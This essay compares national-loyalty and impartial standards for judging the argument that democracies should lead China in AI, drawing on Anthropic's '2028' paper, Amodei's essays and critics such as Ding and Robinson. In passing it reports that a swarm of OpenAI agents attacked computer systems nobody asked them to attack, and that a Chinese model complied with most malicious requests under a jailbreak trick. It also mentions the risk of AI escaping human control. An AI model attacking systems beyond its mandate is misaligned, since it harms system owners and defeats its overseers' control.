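# National loyalty and impartial judgement in the case for democracies to lead in AI

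## The argument for a democratic lead and the two standards for judging it

Many people in American politics and the AI industry argue that democracies should build the most capable AI before authoritarian states do, because it would be worse if a government like China's controlled it. "Worse" can mean worse for the speaker's own country or worse for the world, and speakers often switch between the two without saying so.

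Tomás B. (2025) posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on the forum LessWrong that April. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, USG for the US government, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Tomás B., who is "neither an American citizen nor a Chinese citizen," asked why such a person should expect AI aligned to the American government, meaning AI that pursues that government's aims, to be better than AI aligned to China's, and what life would be like "as a non-citizen in each system." Tomás B. suspected that the whole picture of a national race was wrongheaded and took it up only for the sake of argument. Because prominent advocates seemed to treat the preference for the American side as an axiom, Tomás B. also asked whether anyone had written down a reason for it.

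### Four premises

The advocates' case rests on regime type: whether a state is a democracy, whose citizens can remove their leaders in free elections, or authoritarian. Nationality is not supposed to matter, so by the argument's own terms a lead held from Tokyo would serve as well as one held from Washington. Few people state the case in full, but most versions need all of these steps:

1. Some state or group of allied states will lead in the most capable AI.
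2. It would be worse for an authoritarian state to lead than for a democracy to lead.
3. If the democracies race, an authoritarian lead becomes less likely.
4. Making it less likely is worth the danger that racing adds.

The conclusion is that democracies should race, meaning they should develop AI faster and accept more risk to stay ahead of a rival state. A commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong essay of June 2026, lays out a similar argument, in which AI helps rulers concentrate and entrench power, a large enough lead in AI might let one state impose its will on others, and the world would probably become more authoritarian if China had such a lead. The commenter calls this reasoning sloppy and thinks it can justify racing only where the rivals fail to coordinate, and then only with great regret.

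The strength of the argument depends on what a lead brings. Some advocates mean what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", an edge large enough for complete world domination. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could gain such an advantage soon enough to justify the effort, and points out that it failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq while far stronger than any of its opponents. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* denies that AI has a clear finish line and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. On that view, a lead means being some months ahead, and an authoritarian lead, though perhaps still bad, is less bad than authoritarian world rule. Erich Grunewald, replying to Tomás B., thought that people very rarely face a choice between American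 and Chinese AGI, and more often face one between American AGI with China six to twelve months behind and American AGI with China three to six months behind.

Racing adds dangers of its own, and Mateusz lists the main ones. Developers in a hurry may cut corners on safety and lose control of what they build. A state that expects to lose may attack its rival first. Whoever controls the winning system may gather so much power that the democracy the race was meant to protect decays from within. This last danger also affects the comparison of regimes, because a democratic lead is worth having only while the state that holds it remains a democracy.

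### The contest in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but no estimate of the gap is generally accepted. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The Asia Society estimates a gap of two to three months. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

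Washington's main instrument is its control over the sale of advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run their models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and they have ordered few of them while China builds up its own chip industry. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved against companies getting round the limits by renting computing power in data centres outside China. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

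The American and Chinese governments also negotiate with each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a first step in September. In November, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this in an interview and also said that American labs had to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports.

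The case for racing assumes that it makes an authoritarian lead less likely. A lead can grow because the leader speeds up or because the follower slows down. Chip limits slow the follower without requiring any American lab to take more risk, so a person can want a democratic lead and oppose racing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the figure to look for is the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, built on domestic computing, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's output). If the American-derived part is large, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, and slowing down would shrink the lead by less than the raw gap suggests.

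Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants that the more AI matters, the more it matters that the free world gets it first, but argues that safety measures affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". Racing may also provoke the rival. Advocates commonly reply that China would race whatever the United States did. Mateusz, however, found little sign, as of early 2025, that Beijing was seeking world domination through AI, and thought that an American crash programme might give it the motive. Advocates may still be right, but that depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, which cannot be determined from the length of a lead in months.

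### Worse for whom

Whether some state will lead in AI and whether racing changes which one are factual questions, with the same answers for a voter in Ohio and a shopkeeper in Nairobi. But whether an outcome is "worse" or racing is "worth it" depends on whose losses count, and the argument is incomplete until the speaker has settled that.

Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, distinguishes several things that a Chinese victory might mean. China might overthrow Western governments, a fear that Panickssery considers unfounded. It might gain so much wealth and prestige that much of the world copied its institutions instead of Western ones. Or it might only make its own regime safe from overthrow, including by a victorious United States. Different people would lose in each case. Conquest would first harm the citizens of Western states. A loss of prestige would hurt the West, but the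 effect on a country that copied Chinese institutions would depend on how well they worked there. A Communist Party that nobody could ever remove would most harm the people of China, whom American speakers seldom count among those who would benefit from winning the race.

An outcome can be judged by two standards. The own-bloc standard asks how well it serves the speaker's own country and its allies. The impartial standard gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, whatever their nationality. The first reflects national partiality, the view that compatriots' interests matter more than foreigners'. The second reflects cosmopolitanism, which holds that every person has equal moral standing regardless of citizenship. Many people hold some of each view. They would save a compatriot before a foreigner, but deny that they may harm the foreigner to do it.

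Whether democracies should race to lead in AI can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose that racing adds a small chance of losing control of AI altogether, which would be a disaster for everyone alive. An American official who judges by the own-bloc standard, counting only the interests of the United States and its allies, weighs that chance against the security and influence they would lose under an authoritarian lead, and may well decide to race. A shopkeeper in Nairobi faces the same added chance of disaster, but in return she gets a change in which foreign government has the upper hand. That could be worth a great deal to her or very little, depending on how each government treats people it doesn't answer to. Americans can vote out a government that abuses them, but she can't, so their democracy protects her only as far as American voters care about her or American institutions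 restrain what their government does abroad. If her interests and those of everyone in her position count equally with the official's, the same facts may no longer support racing.

Judging impartially can also strengthen the case for a democratic lead, because it counts the more than a billion people in China, whom the own-bloc standard leaves out. If the Chinese Communist Party's control of AI would end their chance of ever choosing their rulers, an impartial judge has to count that as an enormous loss.

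Some of a leader's gains are positional, meaning they come from being ahead, so one side's gain is another's loss. Prestige and bargaining power are largely positional. Such gains can count heavily by the own-bloc standard but nearly cancel out by the impartial one. Mateusz adds that even the winner of an arms race can gain power relative to its rival and still end up worse off than if nobody had raced. Gains to the bloc also don't reach everyone inside it. The June 2026 essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* grants that an American victory makes sense for those in power and for people heavily invested in the labs, then asks, "But what about for the rest of us?"

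The impartial standard gives equal weight to every person's interests. It does not require treating two governments as equals, and it leaves open what counts as an interest. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* measures a Chinese-led future by human flourishing, from a broadly utilitarian view, and concedes that the picture becomes considerably worse for anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. Two readers could both apply the impartial standard and still disagree about China because they disagree about what is good for a person.

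### Loyalty, belief and the mixture of the two

A resident tells a town meeting that the new bus line should run down her street because that route would serve the town best. She may be right, but the route would save her ten minutes a day either way, and her neighbours cannot tell from her claim alone whether she has compared the other routes.

Suppose a woman campaigns for a bus route down her street, which would save her ten minutes. If she says she wants it because she lives there, she is openly partial, like a politician who says that a government's job is to put its own people first. Listeners can object that the politician gives foreigners too little weight, but the politician hasn't misled them. If she has looked at where people live and work and sincerely believes the route is best for everyone, her view of the general good happens to favour her. Many advocates of a democratic lead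 in AI are in that position, since they think an American lead would be better for Kenyans and Chinese as well as for Americans. But if she cares only about her ten minutes and talks about the town because it sounds better, she is presenting loyalty as impartiality.

In the AI debate, the word "we" makes it easy to move between the two standards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who specifies that "we" means "the United States and the West". Other speakers leave listeners to decide whether it means a bloc of countries or all of humanity. Mateusz suspects that race advocates either assume without argument that American values are superior to those of other countries, or do not care which values would be good for those countries. The first is an unsupported belief about the general good, and the second is partiality. A person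 may hold both attitudes without knowing which one leads them to support the race.

Someone who mistakes loyalty for impartial judgement may still be right. The resident's address is not evidence against the route, as low passenger numbers would be. Similarly, showing that an American official reasons from loyalty does not show that the American and Chinese systems are equally good, or that a democratic lead would be no better for the world. It removes one reason to take the official's word, but the two systems still have to be compared. Someone with no American loyalties can compare them and reach the same conclusion as the official. Afterimage, a non-American commenter who answered Tomás B.'s question, thought it quite clear that Americans would be better off if America won. For people who are neither American nor Chinese, Afterimage had trouble seeing a good outcome under either country's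 current leader, but still judged that "on balance, America has the edge".

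## Whose benefit companies, governments and critics appeal to

Advocates of a democratic lead usually promise several benefits at once, which would go to different people. Everyone would gain if a lead made developers less likely to lose control of AI. People living under a police state would gain if it stopped that state from automating its surveillance, and the advocates' own bloc would gain if it protected American power stations from Chinese hackers. Other benefits are positional and produce no net gain, as when an American company wins a contract that would otherwise have gone to a Chinese one.

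An impartial judge still counts benefits to her own bloc, since a blackout harms people in Ohio just as it harms people in Nairobi. But she can't give a blackout in Ohio extra weight, and she has to subtract any harm the same policy does to people elsewhere.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

*2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes two possible futures. In the first, the US government closes the loopholes that let Chinese developers obtain American chips and stops them from distilling American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, the government fails to act, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster and selling it more cheaply. Anthropic wants the first future and proposes policies to bring it about.

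Anthropic begins by arguing that if regimes that treat AI as a means of repression and military advantage lead its development, things are less likely to go well "for those regimes' own citizens or anyone else", which covers all of humanity. But its stated policy objective is to protect "the national security interests of the US and other democracies", which covers only the democratic bloc. The benefits it expects from a large lead fall into all four groups.

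| Benefit that Anthropic expects | Who would receive it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Labs and governments can take more time over safety | Everyone | The leader uses its lead to slow down |
| The Communist Party can automate less repression at home | People in China | A delay of a year or two does lasting good |
| Fewer foreign governments buy Chinese tools of repression | People under authoritarian rule elsewhere | Those governments can't get similar tools from another supplier |
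| Chinese hackers and armed forces become less dangerous | Mainly the own bloc | The lead deters Beijing more than it provokes it |
| American AI runs the world economy, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing | Nobody on balance, as far as the gain is positional | Customers could have got comparable AI from China |

The safety benefit extends to the most people. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the United States and China were level at every stage, almost nothing would hold either back, because AI has so much economic and military value. A country that is well ahead has time to stop and test. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the thirteen top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. When the US government's testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards,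 DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

Those figures are a reason to prefer that American labs build the most capable models, but they don't show that a longer American lead would make Chinese models safer. Chinese labs often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon could still use a Chinese model two years behind once it was good enough, so the lead would only delay the threat. A lead over China also doesn't guarantee that American labs will slow down. In Anthropic's first scenario, several of them share the frontier, and competition among them could use up the time the lead provides.

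People in China have more at stake. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, and that AI may remove that need. Yet even in the first scenario, China matches the American capabilities of 2028 by 2029 or 2030, so the Party still gets the tools to automate repression, a year or two later. It also may not need the best model to read its citizens' messages. A lead would do Chinese citizens lasting good if the United States used it to change how their government treats them. Anthropic expects the lead to give the United States leverage over China, but the examples it gives are AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also expects that leading systems shaped by democratic values will make it harder for authoritarian states to violate rights, but Chinese police would presumably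 use Chinese systems.

Protection against attack mainly benefits the leading country's own bloc. Anthropic gives the example of its Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Some of the protection would reach other countries, since in the second scenario Chinese hackers also gain access to infrastructure in most of the world. But if the United States has the model, it can get into other countries' infrastructure too, and a Kenyan has to consider both dangers. She may also benefit directly from the leader's use of the model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in one month with it than in all of 2025. Those fixes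 protect Firefox users everywhere, including in China.

A very large lead might provoke an attack on the bloc that holds it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort while it still could. If that is right, extending their lead could make the United States and its allies less secure, which would count against it even if only their own bloc's benefit mattered.

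The market benefits are the hardest to defend to someone outside both blocs. In the second scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through the poorer countries of the Global South, running second-tier models that are cheap and still effective. Anthropic treats this as a loss because it gives the Chinese leadership influence over those markets. A shopkeeper in Nairobi would notice the low price first. In the first scenario, Chinese companies compete only in a narrow group of autocracies, so she has fewer suppliers. Her country's dependence on Chinese data centres could harm her later if Beijing used it to pressure her government. But "locking in" American infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends, would give Washington similar leverage.

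Anthropic also switches between "democracies" and "America". It wants democracies to lead, and it credits Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands with much of the technology in advanced chips. But in its first scenario, every frontier lab is in the United States. A Dutch voter has no more power than a Kenyan to remove an American president. Her benefit from a democratic lead depends on the alliance, and on how the United States treats its allies once it needs them less.

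### Amodei's promises to the rest of the world

Anthropic's paper covers how to get a lead in more detail than how to use one. Amodei had already proposed a plan for using one in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. Under this plan, an "entente" of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer a share in the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would find themselves better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

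Amodei wants democracies to have the upper hand both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. For the second aim, he suggests that democracies could offer information and AI services that dictators couldn't block, and that every dissident could have an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. If this worked, people in China would gain much more than a delay. Amodei doesn't treat this as assured, and says he sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy.

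The plan fits badly with another part of the same essay, where Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he speaks of dignity and equality as things "that we owe to every human being on earth". Benefits owed to everyone can't also be a reward for joining a coalition. Suppose that AI helps to produce a single-dose malaria vaccine, and that Kenya's government, which trades with both sides, declines to back the entente. The coalition should send the vaccine if Kenyans are owed it, but hold it back if it is a reward for joining.

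Amodei could resolve this by leaving medicine out of the bargain. He could also make an impartial argument that the conditions would spread democracy fast enough to help more people than they hurt. But ordinary people would suffer if their governments refused the conditions, and those living under dictators have the least influence over that decision.

Amodei says more about people under authoritarian rule in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the Chinese people are "most likely to suffer" from the Communist Party's use of AI for repression, and that they have no voice in what their government does. He also argues that a stable balance between rival AI powers would not be good enough, because each could repress its own population, which would have no hope of overthrowing it. That argument doesn't depend on China threatening anyone abroad. Elsewhere he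 does appeal to his own bloc's interests, as when he warns against selling China the tools to "possibly conquer us militarily".

The same essay ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. The Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic states with large data centres and AI companies. Amodei would therefore arm democracies, but within limits that include a ban on domestic mass surveillance. The ban protects the citizens of the democracy that operates the system, but not a foreigner whose messages an American agency reads. Foreigners would gain more from another of his proposals, an international taboo under which large-scale AI surveillance could in some cases count as a crime against humanity. A democracy could adopt the ban by passing a law, but the taboo needs the agreement of governments that have reasons to refuse.

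By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step would restrain the American labs from racing one another, which addresses the weakness in the argument that a lead leaves time for safety.

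Bauschard quotes the passage about China from that essay, in which Amodei says a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei argues that projects associated with the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, which would endanger everyone. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, which would mainly endanger the democracies themselves. Bauschard sees a contradiction, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control yet expects it to serve the Chinese state obediently. This isn't quite a contradiction, since Amodei considers the two cases separately. But both cases also apply to American AI, and if it escapes control, democracies get none of the security that a lead is supposed to bring.

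According to Bauschard, Amodei would let developers in democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The leader can then use its lead to take more care, and everyone benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but repeated that developers should slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei tells people who worry about China that the United States has other ways of restraining it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. So Amodei still holds that an authoritarian lead would be worse, but no longer wants developers to accept more risk to avoid it.

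### Dominance as a goal

Some advocates put much more weight on being ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In one of them, "The Free World Must Prevail", he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI, and asks whether "we" can "maintain our preeminence over the authoritarian powers". Both blocs can survive, but only one can be pre-eminent, so only pre-eminence is a positional benefit.

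Aschenbrenner connects the two by claiming that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage. If so, no country in second place would be safe. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the danger as global, because China might be able to set up a stable totalitarian world regime if it developed superintelligence first. An impartial judge would give that possibility great weight. She would also have to ask how the United States would treat everyone else if it won the same advantage, since the greater the advantage, the more foreigners would have to rely on American self-restraint, with no rival left to restrain it.

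OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a similar pair of futures in a July 2024 op-ed for *The Washington Post*. In one, a US-led effort spreads AI's benefits, and in the other, authoritarian governments use AI to entrench their power. Altman's first future promises benefits to everyone, but the company's later comments on the Trump administration's AI plan put more emphasis on winning. As Transformer reports, OpenAI wrote of ensuring that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevailed over the Chinese Communist Party's kind. It mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules on the data that companies use to train AI. Such rules would benefit American AI companies but have no obvious benefit for Chinese dissidents.

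The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 is the plainest of these documents. According to Transformer, it opens with the statement that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance in AI". A country can be dominant only relative to others. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that winning meant the world running on American technology "rather than China's". A country that adopts American technology may well benefit, but it would also benefit from equally good technology from elsewhere. Anyone arguing for American dominance therefore has to show that American technology is better or safer for the countries that adopt it.

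Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a post that Transformer quotes, arguing that AI safety would really be at risk if any country but the United States set the world's standard. Safety benefits everyone, but Bessent ties it to one country. Taken literally, his statement implies that a standard set by Japan or Canada would threaten safety as much as one set by China, so whether a country is a democracy makes no difference.

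The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this way of thinking to a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that the contest is zero-sum and that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. If the contest were zero-sum, an impartial judge would have no reason to care who won. To persuade such a judge, advocates have to point to something beyond the contest, such as how people would fare under the winner's rule or the chance that neither side keeps control of what it builds.

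### China's offer to humanity

The Chinese government presents its AI policy as serving the whole world. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes exclusive blocs that hold other countries back. In July 2025 the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, likely to be based in Shanghai.

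Poorer countries would benefit from cheap models, training and data centres if China delivered them. An equal right for every country to develop AI, however, benefits governments. A Uyghur whom the police track with facial recognition gains nothing from China having that right. Chinese policy also stresses national sovereignty, which leaves each government free to decide how it uses AI on its own population. So "humanity" in the official documents largely means a community of states, with little place for people who need protection from their own state.

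Some of the programme also serves China directly. The Initiative opposes the kind of obstruction that American chip controls create, and China is their main target. An organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over global rules, and that influence is as positional as the influence American officials want for Washington. Kenya could still gain if the rivalry between the two countries gave it better offers to choose from.

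Individual Chinese researchers make a more personal version of the claim. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who speaks for neither the company nor the state. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu starts to describe a future in which AI raises everyone's standard of living, but breaks off, worried that censors would block the post. Open, cheap AI is appealing by the impartial standard because access wouldn't depend on which coalition a person's government had joined. But openness would also help anyone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards, and it may not last, since Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

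### What Ding and Robinson object to

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that Anthropic's paper offers a false choice between the company's own programme and authoritarian rule over AI. He also sees a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare the fear that Chinese AI will spread repression to the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet didn't liberate China, Russia or Iran. By the same reasoning, Chinese technology shouldn't make a government more repressive unless that government had already embraced authoritarianism.

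Ding also doubts that the world will divide into users of American AI and users of Chinese AI. Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and it used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove its censorship. If technologies mix like this, a Kenyan who uses a Chinese model isn't choosing a Chinese future. These objections weaken Anthropic's claim that third countries would benefit. They do less to weaken the claim about repression inside China, where the government embraced authoritarianism long ago.

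Ding also disputes Anthropic's expectation that armies will field new AI capabilities within weeks. His research on earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took much longer to spread. Electricity, for instance, changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He adds that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, so China may be slow to use the models it has. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a year or two brings less security, and the drawbacks of chip controls matter more. These controls may, for example, push China to build chips that the United States can't control.

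A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI improving massively in a short time. The objection has become stronger since May because, as Amodei reports, AI is now helping to build its successors. Ding answers that organisations have to change as well. When a team of three engineers at OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor work by AI. Better models may clean up their own work, but an army has more to reorganise than a small team does.

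Ding also questions the safety argument, which matters more than the others by the impartial standard. He cites a paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to an AI race makes it more dangerous when capability is low but can make it safer when capability is high. Reducing the number of close competitors therefore does not always improve safety. He welcomes Anthropic's wish to talk to Chinese experts about safety, but points out that tighter chip controls will make cooperation harder, though he allows that the controls might still be worth it.

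Anthropic could fairly answer that its scenarios are only illustrations, since it calls them hypothetical and denies that the competition has a finish line. But each scenario combines many things, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference between them comes from the American lead. The first has a large lead together with rapid growth, safe AI and respect for civil liberties, while the second has a small lead together with repression and hacking. If a Kenyan clinic could treat more patients by using AI, for example, it could do so with a Chinese model too. A third possibility is that the United States gains a commanding lead and its government abuses it, which Amodei ranked second among the dangers in January.

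In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Nathan Robinson argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats people inside its borders, not whether it threatens other countries. He would judge the danger a country poses to others by whether it is aggressive, and he considers the American record in this century far worse than the Chinese one. He thinks a bloc of democracies arming against a bloc of autocracies could lead to a world war, because each side would take the other's defensive measures for aggression.

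Robinson is right that "China will attack the United States" does not follow from "China represses its citizens" without a further premise. Amodei's premise is that AI would give China the power to dominate other countries, and a state's restraint while it was weaker is limited evidence of how it would behave once it was much stronger. But that argument applies to any state, democratic or not. To establish that regime type matters, Amodei would have to show that authoritarian governments are more likely than democracies to use such power abroad.

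Robinson's point weakens the national-security case and leaves the impartial case mostly intact. He grants that it would be disturbing if the Chinese government used AI to entrench its power over its people, but says it isn't clear why the United States would fear this unless China threatened it. He is judging by the own-bloc standard. By the impartial standard, repression that never harms an American is still a reason to want a different government to lead. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on whether an American lead would relieve the repression at all, and on how many people elsewhere would suffer from American aggression if Robinson is right about it.

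### Commercial interests and hidden motives

Companies also gain from talk of a race. Transformer traces such talk back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. After *Situational Awareness* came out, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

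Companies cite the goal of beating China to support opposite policies. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, calls export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs that want those chips, argues that America will win by withholding them. At least one of the companies is wrong about what would help the United States, and each recommends the policy that suits its business.

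Critics with very different politics have pointed to Anthropic's self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company calling for a slower pace is itself winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a Daily Wire opinion piece, a nationalist writer accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would cement its market dominance, and of treating its own interests as the nation's. The writer agrees that America should beat China, but objects that Anthropic appeals to the good of its own bloc in order to benefit itself.

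None of this establishes what Anthropic's leaders want. Stopping distillation would protect the company's products from imitators, and Anthropic may also sincerely believe that doing so would protect the world. Some of its choices look costly. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that Anthropic had barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, which meant turning away customers. A cynic would reply that the ban also gained it political support in Washington.

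A reader also cannot infer much from a speaker stressing American interests in one place and humanity's in another. People who want a government to act usually explain how its voters would benefit, whatever their own reasons are. In that testimony, Chhabra told American senators that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first", which is openly partial. Amodei (2025), writing in *The Wall Street Journal* for an incoming American administration, promised "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that he speaks mainly in terms of US policy because Anthropic is an American company, and that most of his recommendations are relevant elsewhere too.

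An argument's structure is easier to judge than its author's motives, because a reader can remove every appeal to the interests of the author's own bloc and check whether the conclusion still follows. Anthropic's argument is then left with two main claims, that a lead gives time for safety and that it denies the Chinese Communist Party tools of repression. Together, these claims give someone in Nairobi a reason to want democracies to lead, provided that the leader uses the time for safety and that delaying the Party's access to these tools does Chinese citizens lasting good. They give that person much less reason to want Chinese companies kept out of Kenya's market, unless those companies would sell surveillance there.

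## How to tell an impartial judgement from a loyal one, with a worked example

An advocate can remove every mention of her own country from an argument and still be judging from loyalty, because loyalty also affects which dangers she thinks of. Moral philosophers have developed several ways to notice this, and the historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr added a warning about powerful states that speak for everyone. A reader can apply all of these to one sentence from Anthropic's first scenario, in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028: "The United States' overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression."

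The sentence looks impartial, because war harms people on every side and many people with no stake in American power would welcome less of it.

### The eyes of a third person

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith compared selfishness to an effect of perspective. From his desk, a huge landscape of lawns, woods and mountains seemed only to fill a small window. He could compare its size with the room's only by imagining himself equally far from both. In the same way, he thought, a small gain of our own looks bigger than a stranger's greatest concern until we view both "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either of us. He called this imagined judge the impartial spectator.

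Smith's best-known example is about China. If an earthquake swallowed the whole empire, a humane European would express sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade, and then sleep soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night. Yet the idea of sacrificing a hundred million Chinese lives to save the finger would horrify him. Smith argues that our feelings stay selfish, but when we have to act, conscience reminds us that each of us is "but one of the multitude".

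Smith didn't blame people for feeling little about strangers whom they could neither help nor hurt. He thought worrying about such strangers was as pointless as worrying about the world in the moon. A government deciding whether to race in AI can't use that excuse, since racing may add to the danger for everyone alive.

Someone with no connection to either country would want to know whose aggression Anthropic means. An overwhelming American advantage might well deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but it would also leave other countries less able to deter an American attack on them. The sentence mentions only the first effect, and an outsider would consider it incomplete without an estimate of the second.

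Smith was pessimistic about relations between states. When two nations quarrel, he wrote, neutral nations are "the only indifferent and impartial spectators" of how each behaves, but they are almost out of sight. Each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his hostility, and pleases them most by "enraging and offending their enemies". They applaud an ambassador who dupes a foreign minister, and they regard a just man who declines to take an unfair advantage as a fool who doesn't understand his business. An American official would win little praise for telling colleagues that American superiority might endanger Kenyans, nor would a Chinese official for saying the same of Chinese superiority.

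Neutral people can judge badly too. Someone in Nairobi may know little about policing in Xinjiang or American surveillance law, and a government that buys from both sides may profit from the rivalry and want it to continue. Most people who use Smith's method also have to imagine the spectator, and they're likely to give him opinions from their own upbringing. An American, for example, may imagine someone who has read only American newspapers. It's also a mistake to assume that an impartial judge must come down halfway between the parties, since a referee who penalises one team more often isn't biased if that team commits more fouls.

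### Fair to whom

A person can be fair among some people and leave out everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman choosing an accountant who may be entirely impartial about the candidates' gender, age and schooling while choosing purely in her own interest.

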